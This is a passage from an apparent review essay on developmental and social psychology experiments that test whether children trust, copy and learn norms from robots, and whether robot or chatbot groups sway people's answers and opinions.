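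The children preferred to learn from the accurate robot, and those who believed more strongly that the robots could think and decide were more likely to prefer it. Perceived agency was therefore associated with being more selective rather than believing whatever a robot said. Children who believe a robot can think may be more likely to distrust it when it makes mistakes.

In the second experiment, 47 other three-year-olds saw two faceless machines that looked a little like plastic sea urchins. A hand pulled a string to make each one talk, in the same robotic voice as before. The children could tell which machine had been accurate, but they did not consistently trust it over the other. Their choices did not depend on how much agency they attributed to the machines.

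Brink and Wellman concluded that psychological agency seems to be critical for young children's trust in social robots. Their evidence fits this but has other explanations. The machines lacked faces, did not interact with the woman and spoke only when someone pulled a string, so children could have taken them for toys that played recordings. The link within the first experiment is a correlation, and more attentive or fluent children might keep better track of accuracy and also give more generous answers about robots' minds. The interview also came after the naming, so hearing the robots' answers could have affected what children said about the robots' minds.

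Flanagan and colleagues looked for the same link and did not find it. In their game, children who believed that the robot could think, or knew good from bad, were no more likely to follow it overall, but children who believed that it knew the answers to many questions followed it more. The adults who attributed more psychological agency to the robot trusted it less.

The children's results fit epistemic vigilance, the theory that listeners weigh a source's competence and honesty, better than they fit an effect of perceived agency itself. But the two sets of results may not conflict. Brink and Wellman measured whether children would trust an accurate robot over an inaccurate one. Flanagan and colleagues measured how often children followed a single robot that was right at first and wrong later. A child who saw that robot as a thinker might follow it more while it was right and abandon it faster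 afterwards, which would cancel out in the total.

Geng and colleagues interviewed the preschoolers before the naming task, so its outcome could not have affected the children's interview answers. Beliefs about agency explained some of the differences in how much children trusted voice assistants and humans. The researchers do not report this for robots, so it is hard to generalize the finding to all machines.

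*Shall I Trust You?* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020) also found no substantial difference between older children's trust in a robot and in a human, although the children attributed far less of a mind to the robot. In this live experiment, 94 Italian children aged 3 to 9 guessed which of two boxes hid a doll, always after a human or a Nao robot had guessed. The researchers counted how many rounds passed before the child followed the partner's guess three times in a row. The partner was right until the child trusted it, then wrong until the child stopped, then right again.

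### Robots with a mind, a heart or a body

None of these researchers randomly assigned children to believe that a machine had more or less agency. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi came closer in three studies with a total of 287 children aged 6 to 9. The robots looked the same apart from their colour, and the researchers changed only what they told children about them.

In the first study, 95 children rated four robots. The "Mind" robot could work things out, remember, make choices and talk to others. The "Heart" robot could feel happiness, sadness and love, and knew "what's nice and what's mean". The "Body" robot could feel hungry, tired or sick. The experimenter introduced the fourth robot by saying, "This robot cannot do any of the things that you can do." Children wanted to learn from the fourth robot less than from any of the others. They also wanted to learn from the Mind robot more than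 from the Body robot, but did not reliably prefer it to the Heart robot.

These descriptions did not say what the first three robots lacked, so children may have assumed that a robot capable of love could also think. In the second study, the researchers told 96 other children what each robot could not do and checked that they understood. This time, the children rated the Mind robot higher than the other two as a source of learning. The average ratings, from 0 to 3, were as follows.

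| Question | No capacities | Mind | Heart | Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How similar is it to kids like you? | 0.52 | 1.32 | 1.46 | 1.40 |
| How much would you want to be friends? | 1.27 | 2.03 | 1.98 | 1.75 |
| How nice is it? | 1.56 | 1.94 | 2.45 | 2.02 |
| How smart is it? | 0.79 | 2.28 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| How much would you like to learn from it? | 0.99 | 2.02 | 1.62 | 1.51 |

In the Body column, children wanted to learn more from a robot that got hungry than from one with no capacities, and even thought it smarter, although getting hungry does not make anyone a better teacher. They may like any robot that resembles them, or they may have been put off by a description that listed only things the robot could not do. Either would make the Mind robot's advantage over the robot with no capacities overstate the effect of thinking and choosing. Comparing the Mind robot with the Heart robot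 is more informative, because both descriptions gave the robot something in common with the child.

Ratings do not show whom children would believe, so in the third study another 96 children made choices. Half did a factual task in the familiar selective trust format, in which two robots gave different names to a new object and the child picked a name. Each child chose nine times, three for each pairing of the Mind, Heart and Body robots.

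From about age seven and a half, children chose the Mind robot over the Heart robot more than 63% of the time, and the odds of choosing it rose by about 50% with each year of age. Children showed no preference between the Heart and Body robots.

The other 48 children did a sharing task. They heard about a community box for children who had no toys, stickers or cookies. The experimenter said that two robots had given different amounts and asked which robot's amount the child would give. When the choice was between the Mind and Heart robots, children of every age chose at chance level. The Heart robot's knowledge of what was nice and what was mean gave it no advantage, although earlier research had found that children prefer emotionally capable moral advisers to intelligent ones.

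The Mind robot did better against the Body robot than against the Heart robot. Children's preference for it over the Body robot grew with age and did not differ reliably between the factual and sharing tasks. With the two tasks combined, children aged eight and a half and older chose the Mind robot more often than chance. So only the comparison with the Heart robot supports the idea that a thinking mind matters for facts but not for social conduct.

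The sharing task is also a weak test of learning how to behave. The children gave nothing away themselves, and they chose which robot to match without hearing how much either had given. Experiments in which children watch a robot give things away, and then decide what to do with their own, test this better.

The researchers also excluded the robot with no capacities from the choice tasks. Every robot in these tasks had some kind of mind, so the results show which kind of mind children favour, but not whether they believe a robot more for having one. In the third study, the researchers reused the descriptions from the first, which did not say what the robots lacked, and did not check that children had understood them. Some of the children who showed no preference may have assumed that all the robots could think.

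Van Straten, Peter and colleagues told children that a robot lacked human psychological capacities. According to Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, the children then saw the robot as less similar to themselves and trusted it less, but felt no less close to it. However, a robot without these capacities also sounds less competent, which may be why the children trusted it less.

### Why the results differ

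Age explains some of the disagreement, but the age pattern differs between experiments. In Flanagan and colleagues' study, younger children were more likely than older children to say that the robot could think for itself and have feelings. If children trusted robots because the robots seemed to have minds, older children should trust robots less, relative to humans, than younger children do. The results of Stower and colleagues' experiment fit this pattern. In Di Dio and colleagues' experiment, however, three-year-olds tended to trust the human more, while seven-year-olds tended to trust the robot more.

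The difference between the tasks may explain this. A grown woman is an obvious authority on what things are called, and older children may understand this better than younger ones. She has no such advantage in guessing where a doll is hidden. Both trends may also be due to chance, since they come from small groups of children at each age.

Children's reactions to a humanlike appearance also change with age. In *Creepiness Creeps In*, Brink, Gray and Wellman showed 240 people aged 3 to 18 either a machine-like robot or a very humanlike one. Those over nine found the humanlike robot creepier, but younger children did not. Making a robot more humanlike might therefore put off a twelve-year-old but not a preschooler.

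Having to choose between two informants can also turn a slight preference into a large difference. A child who thinks a robot and a woman are both probably right still has to pick one, and if most children find the robot a little more interesting, most will pick it. Children who met only one of the two might trust the robot as much as the woman. This could be why Stower and colleagues found that children leaned towards the robot, while Flanagan and colleagues found no overall difference.

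Dolan raises the possibility that the robot is more interesting because it is new. That effect would fade as children got used to robots, and Dolan notes that only longer studies could show whether their trust lasts. Flanagan and colleagues' game lasted only about ten minutes, which is too short to tell.

Breazeal and colleagues used live robots, as did Di Dio and colleagues, but most of the others used videos or pictures. A recorded robot can't look at a child who starts to speak, so the experiments that used recordings leave out the cue that seemed to matter to the 17 children near Boston. Children may also realise that a robot or person in a video can't hear them, which would make the two more alike than they are in a classroom.

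Differences in what else the children knew may explain much of the remaining conflict over perceived agency. The five-year-olds who sided with a robot that showed minimal agency had seen that it was accurate. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi's children had not seen how accurate the robot was, so a description of it as a thinker was their best clue to whether it would know a word. Perceived agency may thus matter most when children have no better evidence of competence. The main exception is Brink and Wellman's three-year-olds, who had seen which machine was accurate and still did not consistently trust it, though they were younger than the age at which children reliably use such records to judge people. An experimenter could test this explanation by showing children two robots with the same record of accuracy and describing only one as a thinker. If the explanation is right, the description should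 matter less the longer the record is.

### From names to norms

Words are conventions, so "fep" is the wrong name for a turkey baster only because people don't call it that. A child who accepts the name from a robot comes to believe something about how people talk, which is close to what Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation. In this respect, we can learn more about norms from naming tasks than from a task about where a doll is hidden.

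However, these experiments leave out normative expectations. The robot also serves only as a source of information about human speakers, never as a possible member of the group, the role in which perceived agency seemed most likely to matter.

Choosing a name also doesn't show that a child has learned it. In Breazeal and colleagues' study, each robot named a favourite animal twice. Later in the same session, nearly all the children could point to the right animal, but none could recall either name. In Flanagan and colleagues' game, a child who followed the partner may only have been doing what seemed most likely to win the round, which is closer to compliance than to learning.

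An experimenter could add the tests from the playroom example to the naming task. The next day, with the robot gone, a puppet would call the object a "dax". Children who objected, or who expected their classmates to say "fep", would have learned a rule about the word.

Even that experiment would provide little evidence about moral norms. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi cite earlier studies in which children preferred to get facts from technology, but not personal, emotional or moral information. Children who readily believe a robot about the name of an object may be much less willing to believe it about what is fair.

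## Experiments on what children copy from robots

Children learn many rules by copying what others do, without hearing anyone state them. Experiments on copying are therefore closer to everyday norm learning than experiments on the names of objects. In copying experiments, the robot is also an example to follow, not just a source of information about how people talk.

### Useless steps

Most experiments on how preschoolers copy robots are about overimitation, which means copying actions that aren't needed to reach the goal. Children may do this because they think the actions are a rule, because they mistakenly believe the actions help cause the result, or because they want to be liked.

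In *Preschoolers' Motivation to Over-Imitate Humans and Robots*, Schleihauf, Hoehl and colleagues tested 107 five- and six-year-olds with a transparent box of golden marbles, which the children could trade for stickers. To get a marble out, a child only had to open a flap and insert a magnetic rod. The box also had a lever and a button, and the children could see that neither affected the marbles.

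Of these children, 29 watched videos of a woman and 34 watched videos of a Nao robot. In the first video, the woman or robot greeted the child, moved the lever, pushed the button and then took out a marble. In the next video, the woman or robot took out a marble directly, and in the last one went back to using the lever and button. After each video, the experimenter told the child to get a marble however they liked, then left the room. The other 44 children tried the box once without seeing a video, to show how often children touch the lever and button out of curiosity. The table shows the average number of useless actions, from 0 to 2.

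| Group | After the first video (with useless steps) | After the second (without) | After the third (with useless steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1.45 | 0.52 | 1.48 |
| Robot | 1.53 | 0.65 | 1.62 |
| No video (one attempt) | 0.39 | – | – |

The children copied the robot about as much as the woman. After the last video, the robot group performed 0.14 more useless actions on average (95% confidence interval about −0.24 to 0.51), so the woman could have had a small advantage, but not a large one. However, most children in both groups performed both useless actions, which left little room for a difference to appear.

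The children had already used the shortcut before the last video, so they probably didn't think the lever was necessary. Some used the shortcut to take the marble out, put it back and then went through the whole routine. This is evidence against the idea that children overimitate only because they wrongly believe that useless steps help produce the result.

But the children do not seem to have learned a lasting rule either. When the model left out the lever and button, most of the children did too, and they then used them no more than children who had seen no video. A child who had learned from the opening video that getting a marble requires the lever might have kept using it. Schleihauf and colleagues suggest that the children may simply have been doing whatever the model did. The children may instead have thought that the model had set the rule and could change it. Having a puppet skip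 the lever after the last video could have helped to separate these explanations.

At the end, the experimenter asked the children whether the model was alive. In the robot group, 33% said yes and 54.5% said no, while 62.5% of the woman's group said yes. Fewer children called the robot alive, but they copied it as much as the woman, which suggests that children need not think a model is alive to copy it. This is only indirect evidence about perceived agency, because a child may think that a robot is not alive but can think and choose. Some children waved back when the robot greeted them.

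### Why another experiment favoured humans

Sommer, Davidson and colleagues (2020) got a different result in *Preschool children overimitate robots, but do so less than they overimitate humans*. The children copied a robot's unnecessary actions, but less than they copied a human's, both when the actions seemed to serve a purpose and when they looked like a ritual.

AllPsych's *Children Will Imitate Robots* appears to describe the same experiment. Children aged 4 to 6 watched a human or a robot open a box with a wooden stick, adding unnecessary actions such as tapping the lid three times. The box held a toy for some children and was empty for others. In this account, the only noticeable difference was that children copied some of the robot's ritual actions less when the box was empty. That would matter because opening an empty box with set gestures is more like a convention than fetching a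 toy is. But the account conflicts with Sommer and colleagues' own summary, which is the better source, so the difference probably was not limited to the empty box.

Differences in design may explain why Schleihauf and colleagues found no such gap. Their robot could not move its hands like a person, so they had the woman copy its movements, for instance pushing the lever with the side of her hand while her palms faced up. This made the two videos comparable, but the woman may have looked odd, and children may have copied her less as a result. The children may also have been trying to please the experimenter, who had played a game with them beforehand and was the same in both groups. So many children scored at the top of the scale that a modest advantage for humans would have been hard to detect. The two experiments are compatible if the true advantage is small.

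Sommer and colleagues explain their result with a practical motive and a social one. In their view, children copy everything at first and drop unnecessary steps later, and they copy more closely when the demonstrator is more socially available to them. The practical explanation fits poorly with the marble experiment, where children dropped the useless steps and then resumed them. The social explanation fits both experiments if a robot that greets children and seems to look at them is nearly as socially available as a woman on a screen.

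Children may also copy a model more if it seems to move by itself. Schleihauf and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by McGuigan and Robertson in which children copied a puppet's useless actions less than a person's. The children could see someone moving the puppet, whereas a robot appears to act on its own. But nobody compared a robot with a puppet in the same experiment, so it isn't clear whether seeming to act independently makes a robot a better model.

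### Removing the robot's social cues

Comparing robots that differ in only one respect would be more informative. Solyst and Pauen, in *Investigating the impact of social and biological cues in children's perception of humanoid robots*, planned such a comparison with children aged five and six. One robot had social cues (a greeting, eyes and a friendly voice) and moved smoothly. Another moved smoothly but had no social cues, and a third had neither the cues nor the smooth motion. Their conference abstract gives no copying rates, so it does not settle whether the cues matter.

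The design could separate some of the theories. If children copied the smooth robot much less without social cues than with them, that would fit both Computers Are Social Actors and natural pedagogy. If they copied the stiff robot even less, that would suggest they also respond to lifelike movement. No robot combined social cues with stiff movement, so the experiment could not show whether social cues make up for stiff movement.

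Even a large effect would be hard to attribute to perceived agency, because children may also like a robot less, or pay less attention to it, when it has no eyes or doesn't greet them.

### Infants and toddlers

Children copy robots well before preschool. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development* (Flatebø, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 29 studies of children aged 2 to 35 months, six of them on imitation. Infants aged two to five months paid more attention to a robot when it moved, but only those aged six to eight months copied its movements. Toddlers aged one to three copied what robots did with objects, such as putting a rattle together and shaking it. They copied robots more as they got older, but copied humans more often than robots.

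Toddlers who had interacted more with a robot beforehand were more likely to copy it. The interaction may have made them more likely to copy the robot, or bolder toddlers may have interacted with it more and copied it more. The second explanation is plausible because researchers in three of the reviewed studies reported that some children were afraid of the robot.

In an experiment by Shoji Itakura and colleagues, children aged 24 to 35 months watched a video of a robot trying and failing to put beads in a cup. They completed the action themselves only if the robot had made eye contact. When the robot succeeded, according to Schleihauf and colleagues, the children copied it without this cue. Signs of agency may therefore help most when a child has to infer the goal, as when the beads fall, and less when the child can see the intended outcome. Conventions often have no visible outcome, so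 such signs might be more useful for learning them, though the bead task did not test that.

The toddler studies mostly concern skills, such as shaking a rattle to make a noise, which work whether or not anyone approves. Overimitation, or copying unnecessary actions, would be closer to norm learning, but toddlers do little of it. In *I wanna be like you*, Dragon and Poulin-Dubois (2025) gave 73 children aged 16 to 21 months an overimitation task and separately measured whether they preferred a human to a robot. This preference, which they treated as a sign of wanting to affiliate with one's own group, was not related to how much the toddlers overimitated.

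That result is weaker evidence than it seems against the theory that children copy useless steps in order to belong. According to Neuroscience News' *Overimitation May Not Signal Social Bonding in Toddlers Just Yet*, overimitation was minimal at this age, and a behaviour that hardly occurs cannot be strongly related to anything. Preferring a human to a robot may also reflect familiarity more than group loyalty. In Sommer, Redshaw and colleagues' *The early ontogeny of infants' imitation of on screen humans and robots* (2021), children aged one to three copied a robot less than a human. Dragon and Poulin-Dubois interpret this as a preference for members of one's own group, but familiarity could also explain it, since toddlers have had far more practice at learning from people.

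### Giving stickers away

*Can social robots affect children's prosocial behavior?* (Peter, Kühne and Barco, 2021) reports the most direct test of norm learning from a robot's example. In the experiment, 61 children aged 8 to 10 took turns with a robot to play four rounds of a game against a computer. After each round, they could give away stickers. Some children saw a strongly prosocial robot that gave away many stickers, and the others saw a weakly prosocial one that gave away fewer. The researchers recorded whether each child gave anything and how much, and measured the children's beliefs about how many other children give.

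Children who saw the more generous robot gave away more stickers. They also thought that more children give, so the robot changed a descriptive norm, which few robot experiments measure. The more generous robot affected whether children gave anything only in the first of the four rounds, but its effect on how much they gave did not fade and was clearest in the last round.

The sample was small. With about 30 children in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 0.7 standard deviations. A smaller true effect would reach significance mainly when chance made it look larger. The pattern across rounds is weaker evidence than the overall difference because, with two measures checked in each of four rounds, a pattern had eight opportunities to appear by chance.

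The comparison also has no neutral baseline, because every child saw a robot give something. The generous robot may have encouraged giving, the less generous one may have discouraged it, or both. If the less generous robot caused most of the difference, that would mean a machine can make stinginess look normal.

The robot's behaviour changed what the children believed about other children, which is surprising because, if the robot belongs to no group of children, its behaviour should be weak evidence of what children do. The children may have treated it as a fellow player, since it took turns with them against a common opponent. They may have supposed that the adults who set up the robot knew how much children usually give. Or they may have based the belief on their own behaviour, because a child who has just given away many stickers may assume that others would too. Asking the children what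 they expected of others before they had a chance to give would help to test this last explanation.

*Do social descriptive norms about generosity change children's sharing* reports an experiment without robots. In it, 101 children aged 4 to 10 played two rounds of the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of something to give to another who has no say. Between rounds, the children learned of a generous or a selfish descriptive norm. They changed their beliefs about how much others share but not how much they shared themselves, which suggests that the two can change separately.

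If a changed belief is not enough to change sharing, the robot may have affected belief and sharing separately. Its example may have prompted the children to match its gifts and also led them to think that giving was common. In that case, the extra giving was partly copying and might have stopped once the robot was gone. The two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure, including the children's ages and whether the children saw an example.

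Peter and colleagues report a change in what children thought others do, not in what children thought others approve of. They paired each child with a robot and varied only how generous it was, so the study did not test whether a robot that seemed more humanlike, or more able to choose, would have had more influence. A simple counter displaying the same gifts might have had the same effect.

### A word for making machines talk faster

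Parents sometimes worry that children who give orders to voice assistants will speak to people in the same way. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) used a harmless invented habit to test whether children carry over what they learn from an agent to people. Twenty-two children aged 5 to 10 chatted with a cartoon agent on a tablet, while a hidden researcher supplied its replies. The agent told each child that it sometimes spoke very slowly, and that saying "bungo" would remind it to speed up. Fourteen children used the word the first time the agent slowed down, and the rest needed one to three reminders.

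The children then talked to another agent, a parent and a researcher, all of whom slowed their speech without mentioning the word. Parents also tried this at home, usually within a day, and reported what happened.

| Who slowed down | Children who said "bungo" | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Another agent | 17 of 22 | 77% |
| Parent in the laboratory | 13 of 19 | 68% |
| Researcher | 4 of 22 | 18% |
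| Parent at home | 11 of 20 | 55% |

Children said the word to the agents matter-of-factly, but 11 of the 13 who used it with a parent in the laboratory did so playfully or affectionately. One girl smiled and told her mother, "You're not a robot, mama!" before trying it. Several parents later described it as an inside joke. Six of the 19 children said it was strange for a parent to talk like the agents, and one asked the camera whether someone could help her mother.

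When the researcher asked a question slowly, most children waited politely for her to finish. Some looked up sharply, grinned or glanced at their parent, suggesting they had noticed the slowness. She had been in the room while they talked to the agents, so they had no obvious reason to think she wouldn't know the word. They seem to have followed an existing norm against interrupting an adult they hardly knew. One of the four who did use the word was unusually exuberant throughout the interview.

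Children readily used the habit with another machine, and with a parent as a game, but seldom with a near-stranger. Many of those who used it with a parent seem to have found this funny because they understood the habit as a rule for talking to robots. This is reassuring for parents who fear that children will use manners learned from machines with everyone. However, the laboratory session lasted about 46 minutes on average, and a child may talk to a voice assistant for years. The interview was also more formal than the chat with a parent and always came after it, so familiarity may not fully explain why children used the habit more with a parent than with the interviewer.

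It is also doubtful that "bungo" was a norm. Saying it made the agent speak faster, so the children may have only learned how to operate the agent. When one child asked the other agent to speak faster and it stayed slow, the child tried "bungo" and remarked, "Oh, so that does work," which sounds like someone discovering a fact. Hiniker and colleagues could have tested whether any child had learned a rule by having a puppet ask the agent to hurry up in ordinary words and watching whether the child objected.

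Every child learned the word from a talking cartoon agent. The study had no comparison group that learned it from a person or a written instruction, so it cannot show whether the agent's personality made the habit easier to pick up or more likely to spread.

### Holding robots to human rules

Children could also learn more from a robot's conduct if they thought the same rules applied to it as to people. A child who thinks that queuing is only for humans has no reason to treat a robot's queuing as an example. Zeng and colleagues offer some evidence from their study in which preschoolers decided which characters an oncoming vehicle should spare. They tested 36 children on conventions and 38 others on moral conduct. Each child made 32 decisions and rated how appropriate each one was, from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings, combining cases in which the sacrificed character had behaved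 well with those in which it had behaved badly.

| Conduct of the character saved | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Kept conventions | 5.98 | 5.99 |
| Broke conventions | 2.39 | 2.23 |
| Acted morally | 6.20 | 6.32 |
| Acted immorally | 2.09 | 1.77 |

A character's actions affected the children's ratings far more than whether it was a robot. The children rated saving human wrongdoers about 0.3 points higher than saving robot wrongdoers when the wrongdoers had acted immorally, and the gap was about half as large when they had broken conventions. The difference between these two gaps had a p-value of 0.08, and Zeng and colleagues call it suggestive rather than conclusive.

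The task was also an odd way to study conventions, because people who break a convention, such as by jumping a queue, do not normally risk death. The characters were still pictures, and the researchers did not ask whether the children thought robots could suffer. If the children thought a robot could be repaired, they might have valued its survival less without holding it to a different standard.

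Research on fairness shows more directly that children treat robots and people differently. In *When it is ok to give the Robot Less*, 273 children aged 4 to 9 heard about someone dividing things between a child and either another child or a robot. They thought an unequal split was fairer when the robot got less. One of the two experiments also found that children expected a child to be more upset than a robot, and that they treated the two more differently with age. Perceived experience may explain this, since giving a robot less matters less if the robot would not be upset. In a 2019 experiment by Kristyn Sommer and colleagues, which Schleihauf and colleagues describe, children were less concerned about the mistreatment of robots than of living beings, but more concerned about robots than about other nonliving things.

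Children can make all these judgements using rules they learned entirely from people. An experimenter could test whether they can learn a convention from a robot by having the robot line up in an unfamiliar way, such as stepping backwards into the queue, and then using the tests from the playroom example.

### Whether perceived agency was the cause

Children can copy a robot's behavior, and in the sticker experiment the robot's example also changed what they believed about other children. It is much less clear whether the children learned from these robots because they saw them as agents. Schleihauf and colleagues compared a robot with a woman, who differed from it in much more than perceived agency, while Peter and colleagues varied only what the robot did.

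Both experiments would be easy to adapt. Children could watch the same generous robot after hearing either that it decides for itself how many stickers to give or that someone set the number in advance. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi have shown that children of about this age understand descriptions of robots with different kinds of mind. If perceived agency matters, children who think the robot chose to be generous should give more, and should still expect other children to give once the robot has left. Children who heard that someone set the number might also learn a norm, by taking the number as a sign of what the adults in charge wanted. The experimenter would therefore have to say who set it, and should compare a teacher at the children's school with a distant manufacturer. If children learned as much when the teacher set the number as when the robot chose it, they would not need to see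 the robot as an agent to learn a norm from it.

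## Experiments on group pressure from robots and chatbots

In the copying experiments, each child watched a single robot, but people usually encounter a norm as something a whole group does. Since the 1950s, psychologists have used Solomon Asch's task to measure how far a group can sway one person. More recently, researchers have replaced the group with robots and run similar experiments with groups of chatbots.

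### Asch's lines

Asch showed a group one line and three others, and asked each person in turn to say aloud which of the three was the same length as the first. Only one person was a real participant. The rest were actors who answered first, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. People who do the task alone almost never make a mistake, but participants answered wrongly on about a third of those 12 trials. A quarter of participants never conformed. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) gives the error rates for smaller groups: 2.8% against one actor, 12.8% against two and 33.3% against three. One ally who gave the right answer cut the rate to about 5.5%, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026).

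In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for going along with a group. In informational conformity, people think the others may know better and use their answers as evidence. In normative conformity, people go along to be accepted or to avoid standing out, even when they are sure the group is wrong.

Informational conformity only requires that the group is likely to be right. For example, someone whose watch disagrees with three station clocks will probably reset it. Normative conformity makes little sense unless the group can notice disagreement and mind it, so perceived agency should matter more for this kind of conformity.

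Normative conformity is different from norm learning. Participants in Asch's experiments already had a norm against contradicting a roomful of people, and the group's answers were about the length of a line, which is a fact rather than a norm.

### Three robots at the table

In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) gave Asch's task to 60 adults. Twenty worked alone, 20 sat with three human actors, and 20 sat with three Nao robots, each 58 cm tall. The experimenter called the robots Snap, Crackle and Pop and made eye contact with them the way one would with people. The robots blinked and fidgeted, and sometimes looked at the participant after answering, to add pressure.

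The human actors made the adults less accurate on the critical trials, and 83% of the adults' errors matched the actors' answer. The robots had no detectable effect. In log-odds, where zero means no difference from working alone, Vollmer and colleagues estimate an effect of −1.64 for the human group and 0.26 for the robots (95% confidence interval about −0.5 to 1.0). The robots may have swayed adults slightly, but much less than the people did.

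Forty-three children aged 7 to 9 then did the task, 21 alone and 22 with the robots. The University of Plymouth, where the researchers ran the study, reports that the children got 87% right alone and 75% right with the robots. Of the errors they made with the robots on critical trials, 74% matched the robots' answer. Each trial had two wrong answers, so random errors would have matched about half the time. These figures imply that children with the robots gave the robots' wrong answer on a little under one in five critical trials.

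It is unclear why the children conformed. They may have trusted the robots to measure accurately because they were machines, felt uneasy about contradicting strange devices that turned to look at them, or felt the same pressure as Asch's participants. The first explanation is plausible because the children erred on 13% of trials even when alone, so they had some reason to doubt their own judgment. They may also have been obeying the adult who had introduced the robots. Vollmer and colleagues accept this possibility, but reply that robots usually belong to someone and could pass on that person's influence.

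The paper argues that the robots did not merely distract the children, because accuracy did not fall on the six trials where the robots answered correctly. But a distracted child who stopped studying the lines and repeated the robots' answers would also have got those trials right.

The children were not tested with a human group, because every other child at the table would have had to act convincingly. The experiment therefore can't show whether children yield more to robots than to other children, or whether three loudspeakers would have influenced them as much. The evidence is also less precise than it looks, because the standard error that Vollmer and colleagues report is about what one gets by treating every answer as independent, and a child who follows the robots once is likely to do so again.

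The adults' resistance counts against the Computers Are Social Actors prediction that everyone responds socially to machines without thinking. But the adults may still have seen the robots as agents whose approval they did not need. *LLMs Trust Their Own* describes a 1990 study in which public conformity was 58% when the group consisted of fellow members and 8% when it consisted of outsiders. Vollmer and colleagues did not measure how participants perceived the robots, so their results cannot confirm or rule out this explanation.

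### When the right answer is uncertain

In 2014, Jürgen Brandstetter and colleagues found that adults conformed to a human group but not to a group of four Nao robots. Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Conform to Robots*, suspected that the tasks in such studies were too easy, since people who can see the right answer have no use for a robot's opinion. They chose a task with no obvious answer.

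Thirty adults played a card game with three small snowman-shaped robots. In each round, they heard a word such as "irony" and picked the best match from six cards with whimsical drawings. Half of them then saw how many players had picked each card, without names, before making a final choice. In six of the 20 rounds, all three robots picked a different but reasonable card. Participants who saw the robots' choices changed their own in 29% of these rounds, compared with 6% for participants who did not see them.

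The conformity seems to have been mostly informational. When asked why they had changed their answers, 69% of those who saw the robots' choices mentioned the robots' intelligence or the wisdom of a majority. Nobody mentioned peer pressure, although this group gave higher ratings of pressure than the other group. In one round, every participant who saw the robots' choices thought the same card fitted best, and none of them switched. Trust also depended on results. Participants who switched followed the robots in 55% of the next critical rounds if they had turned out to be right, and in 29% if they had been wrong. These percentages come from only about 26 switches, but they are consistent with epistemic vigilance and suggest that toy-like robots can have informational influence.

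However, uncertainty may not be the whole explanation. According to Vollmer and colleagues, Brandstetter's team also used ambiguous lines, and the adults resisted the robots on those too. People may expect a robot to be no better than they are at judging lengths, but not know how good it is at matching pictures to words.

Two later papers report normative conformity in adults. Salomons, Sebo and colleagues (2021), in *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, concluded that groups of robots cause both informational and normative conformity. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Adults still can't resist*, objected that people will seldom face a group made up only of robots. They studied robots as a minority among humans and concluded that a social robot can still induce normative conformity in adults. In a mixed group, though, participants may worry about what the humans think, so it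 is hard to tell how much of the pressure comes from the robot.

### A robot among classmates

Children in mixed groups may pay more attention to one another than to a robot. In *Who will you imitate* (Pusceddu, Cocchella and colleagues, 2025), 72 Italian pupils aged 9 to 14 stood in groups of four facing a Nao robot. The robot called out actions to a popular dance song and performed two of them oddly. For "fly", it held out its arms and tilted like a gliding plane, whereas most children would flap. Pupils performed these two actions in the odd way 21.5% of the time before seeing the robot's versions and 43.8% of the time afterwards.

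Ten of the 18 groups had one pupil who usually moved first. When that pupil copied the robot's odd gesture, 71% of the others did too, compared with 25% when that pupil used the normal gesture. The first mover may have influenced the rest, but classmates may also have similar tastes or may have kept to the gesture they knew.

Flapping for "fly" is a convention, unlike the length of Asch's lines. But the pupils already shared this convention, so the robot had to replace it, which is probably harder than introducing a new one. The pupils were also taking a course on programming Nao and knew that someone had chosen its movements.

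### Chatbots that agree with one another

Researchers can change the number of chatbots in a group without changing the group's arguments. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had just over 90 adults discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chatbots. Participants knew they were talking to AI. One chatbot gave all the prepared arguments, or several took turns giving the same ones.

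Participants who faced three chatbots that opposed their view moved 0.51 points towards the chatbots' position on a six-point scale, while those who faced one moved 0.16 points away. Facing five did not shift opinions reliably more than facing one. Song and colleagues suggest that five chatbots felt coercive and provoked resistance, but they proposed this after seeing the results. The number of chatbots mattered when the topic was video games but not when it was self-driving cars, so the effect may not be general.

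Participants felt more obliged to agree with several chatbots than with one, but did not report taking more information from them. When asked directly, one of the 31 people who faced a single chatbot and six of the 30 who faced five said they had felt pressure. One of the six compared the chatbots to a school clique, "mean girls but with AI." Some of the pressure may have come from a host chatbot, which pointed out when the others agreed.

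Song and colleagues conclude that groups of chatbots have normative but not informational influence. Experiments with factual questions suggest the opposite. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 adults chatted with three chatbots that ran on the same language model. On factual questions, people changed their minds fastest and furthest when all three chatbots opposed them throughout. On questions of value, such as policy preferences, the changes were smaller and less consistent. But people who faced three opponents also read more arguments against their view than people who faced one, so the chatbots' agreement was not the only difference between the conditions.

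In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) also found informational influence. In their experiments, 348 adults in Japan predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, would reoffend, or would want a second date. They then saw the predictions of one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70% of the time, and could change their answer. The table shows how often participants who disagreed with a single adviser or the majority of a panel switched to the advisers' answer.

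| Advice | Income | Reoffending | Second date |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Five advisers, all agreeing | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Five advisers, four against one | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five advisers, three against two | 30% | 21% | 28% |

A single dissenter mattered here too, though the drop from 88% to 74% for income was not statistically significant. The advisers agreed or disagreed on their own in each case, probably agreeing more often when the case was easy and the explanation convincing. Some of the difference between the rows may therefore come from the cases and explanations rather than the size of the majority.

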